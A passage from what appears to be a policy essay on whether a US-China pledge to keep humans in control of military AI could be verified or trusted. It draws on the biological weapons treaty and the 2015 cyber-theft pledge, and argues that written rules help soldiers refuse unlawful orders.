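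The biological weapons treaty that Pasechnik's employers were breaking is the most worrying precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* attributes the treaty's lack of inspections to the large number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research, and the peaceful uses of most of that research. All three factors apply to military AI too. The Soviet Union's promise gave the United States no protection. But President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so the United States hadn't given them up in exchange for that promise.

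### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

The closest precedent between the United States and China is a pledge that Xi and President Barack Obama made in September 2015. Each said that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge still allowed ordinary spying on governments. It set up regular talks but no inspections.

Most of the public evidence on whether China kept its September 2015 pledge not to steal American trade secrets by hacking comes from companies that investigate break-ins to computer networks. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It had found about 60 break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States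 had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the military and bringing its hackers under tighter control. Some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies and accused China of breaking its promise. China denied it. The pledge therefore seems to have helped reduce commercial theft for two or three years at most, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the threats.

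A promise about military AI would lack some of the advantages this one had. American companies could find intruders in their own networks, so the United States had evidence of violations without inspecting anything in China. It could also threaten particular people and firms with charges or sanctions. The United States would have no similar way to find out that a PLA unit had stopped asking operators for approval.

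But stealing a trade secret brings an obvious profit, while taking people out of decisions also endangers the country that does it. A Chinese drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is a problem for Beijing too. The 2015 pledge is therefore most relevant to rules that would make the PLA give up an advantage, and less relevant to the nuclear rule.

That history still affects how senators see new talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner, and that an AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. But James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on AI.

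### Would a promise bind the United States more than China?

Some critics argue, with some justification, that even a promise both sides intend to keep would restrict the United States more than China. If an American commander ignored a president's pledge, an officer might tell a reporter, and a congressional committee could demand an explanation. Chinese newspapers couldn't print such a leak, and nobody in the National People's Congress would hold a hearing. American forces have also used AI in recent campaigns, while China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so limits on using AI in combat would affect American practice first.

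Stokes and Remler at CNAS reply that Washington already has a policy to promote. Their reply applies to Bessent's narrowest wording for Shenzhen as well as to nuclear weapons, but a promise that a person will approve every target would go well beyond the Pentagon's directive.

Even a promise that repeats existing policy makes that policy somewhat harder to change, because the Pentagon can revise its own directive quietly but would find it awkward to go back on the president's word. People who think the directive should be looser will see this as a drawback, while those who worry that a future defence secretary might abandon it will see it as a benefit.

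Stokes and Remler also argue that talks help each side tell accidents from intended uses of AI-enabled weapons. A promise alone does little to help with this, because a government that planned to cheat would make it too. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that China means to keep people in control. If an honest government would make the promise 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one 90 percent of the time, the promise should raise their estimate only to about 51 percent. An invitation to watch a trial is stronger evidence. If an honest government would offer one 60 percent of the time and a dishonest one 20 percent of the time, the invitation should raise the estimate from 50 to 75 percent.

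A precise promise can also help after an accident. If both countries had said publicly that a person must authorise any shot at a crewed ship, and an American drone then fired on a Chinese ship by itself, Washington could admit that the drone had broken an American rule, suspend that type of drone and show Beijing the record of the attack. Chinese leaders might still suspect a lie, but they could compare the explanation with the public rule. If the rule said only that humans should be "involved", almost any explanation would fit it.

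A promise may matter most inside each armed force. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to require soldiers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. Suppose a commander losing drones to jamming tells a technician to switch on a forbidden autonomous mode. Even if no foreign inspector ever learns of the order, a technician who can point to a written rule is in a much better position to refuse than one who merely thinks it's a bad idea.

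For this to happen, the promise has to reach the technician. A statute or a Pentagon regulation could make an order unlawful, but a remark by Bessent on television doesn't. In the PLA, a published statement by Xi would carry great weight, though the military commission he chairs could secretly order the PLA to ignore it. As of 5 December 2026, China's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave its officers nothing of the kind to cite.
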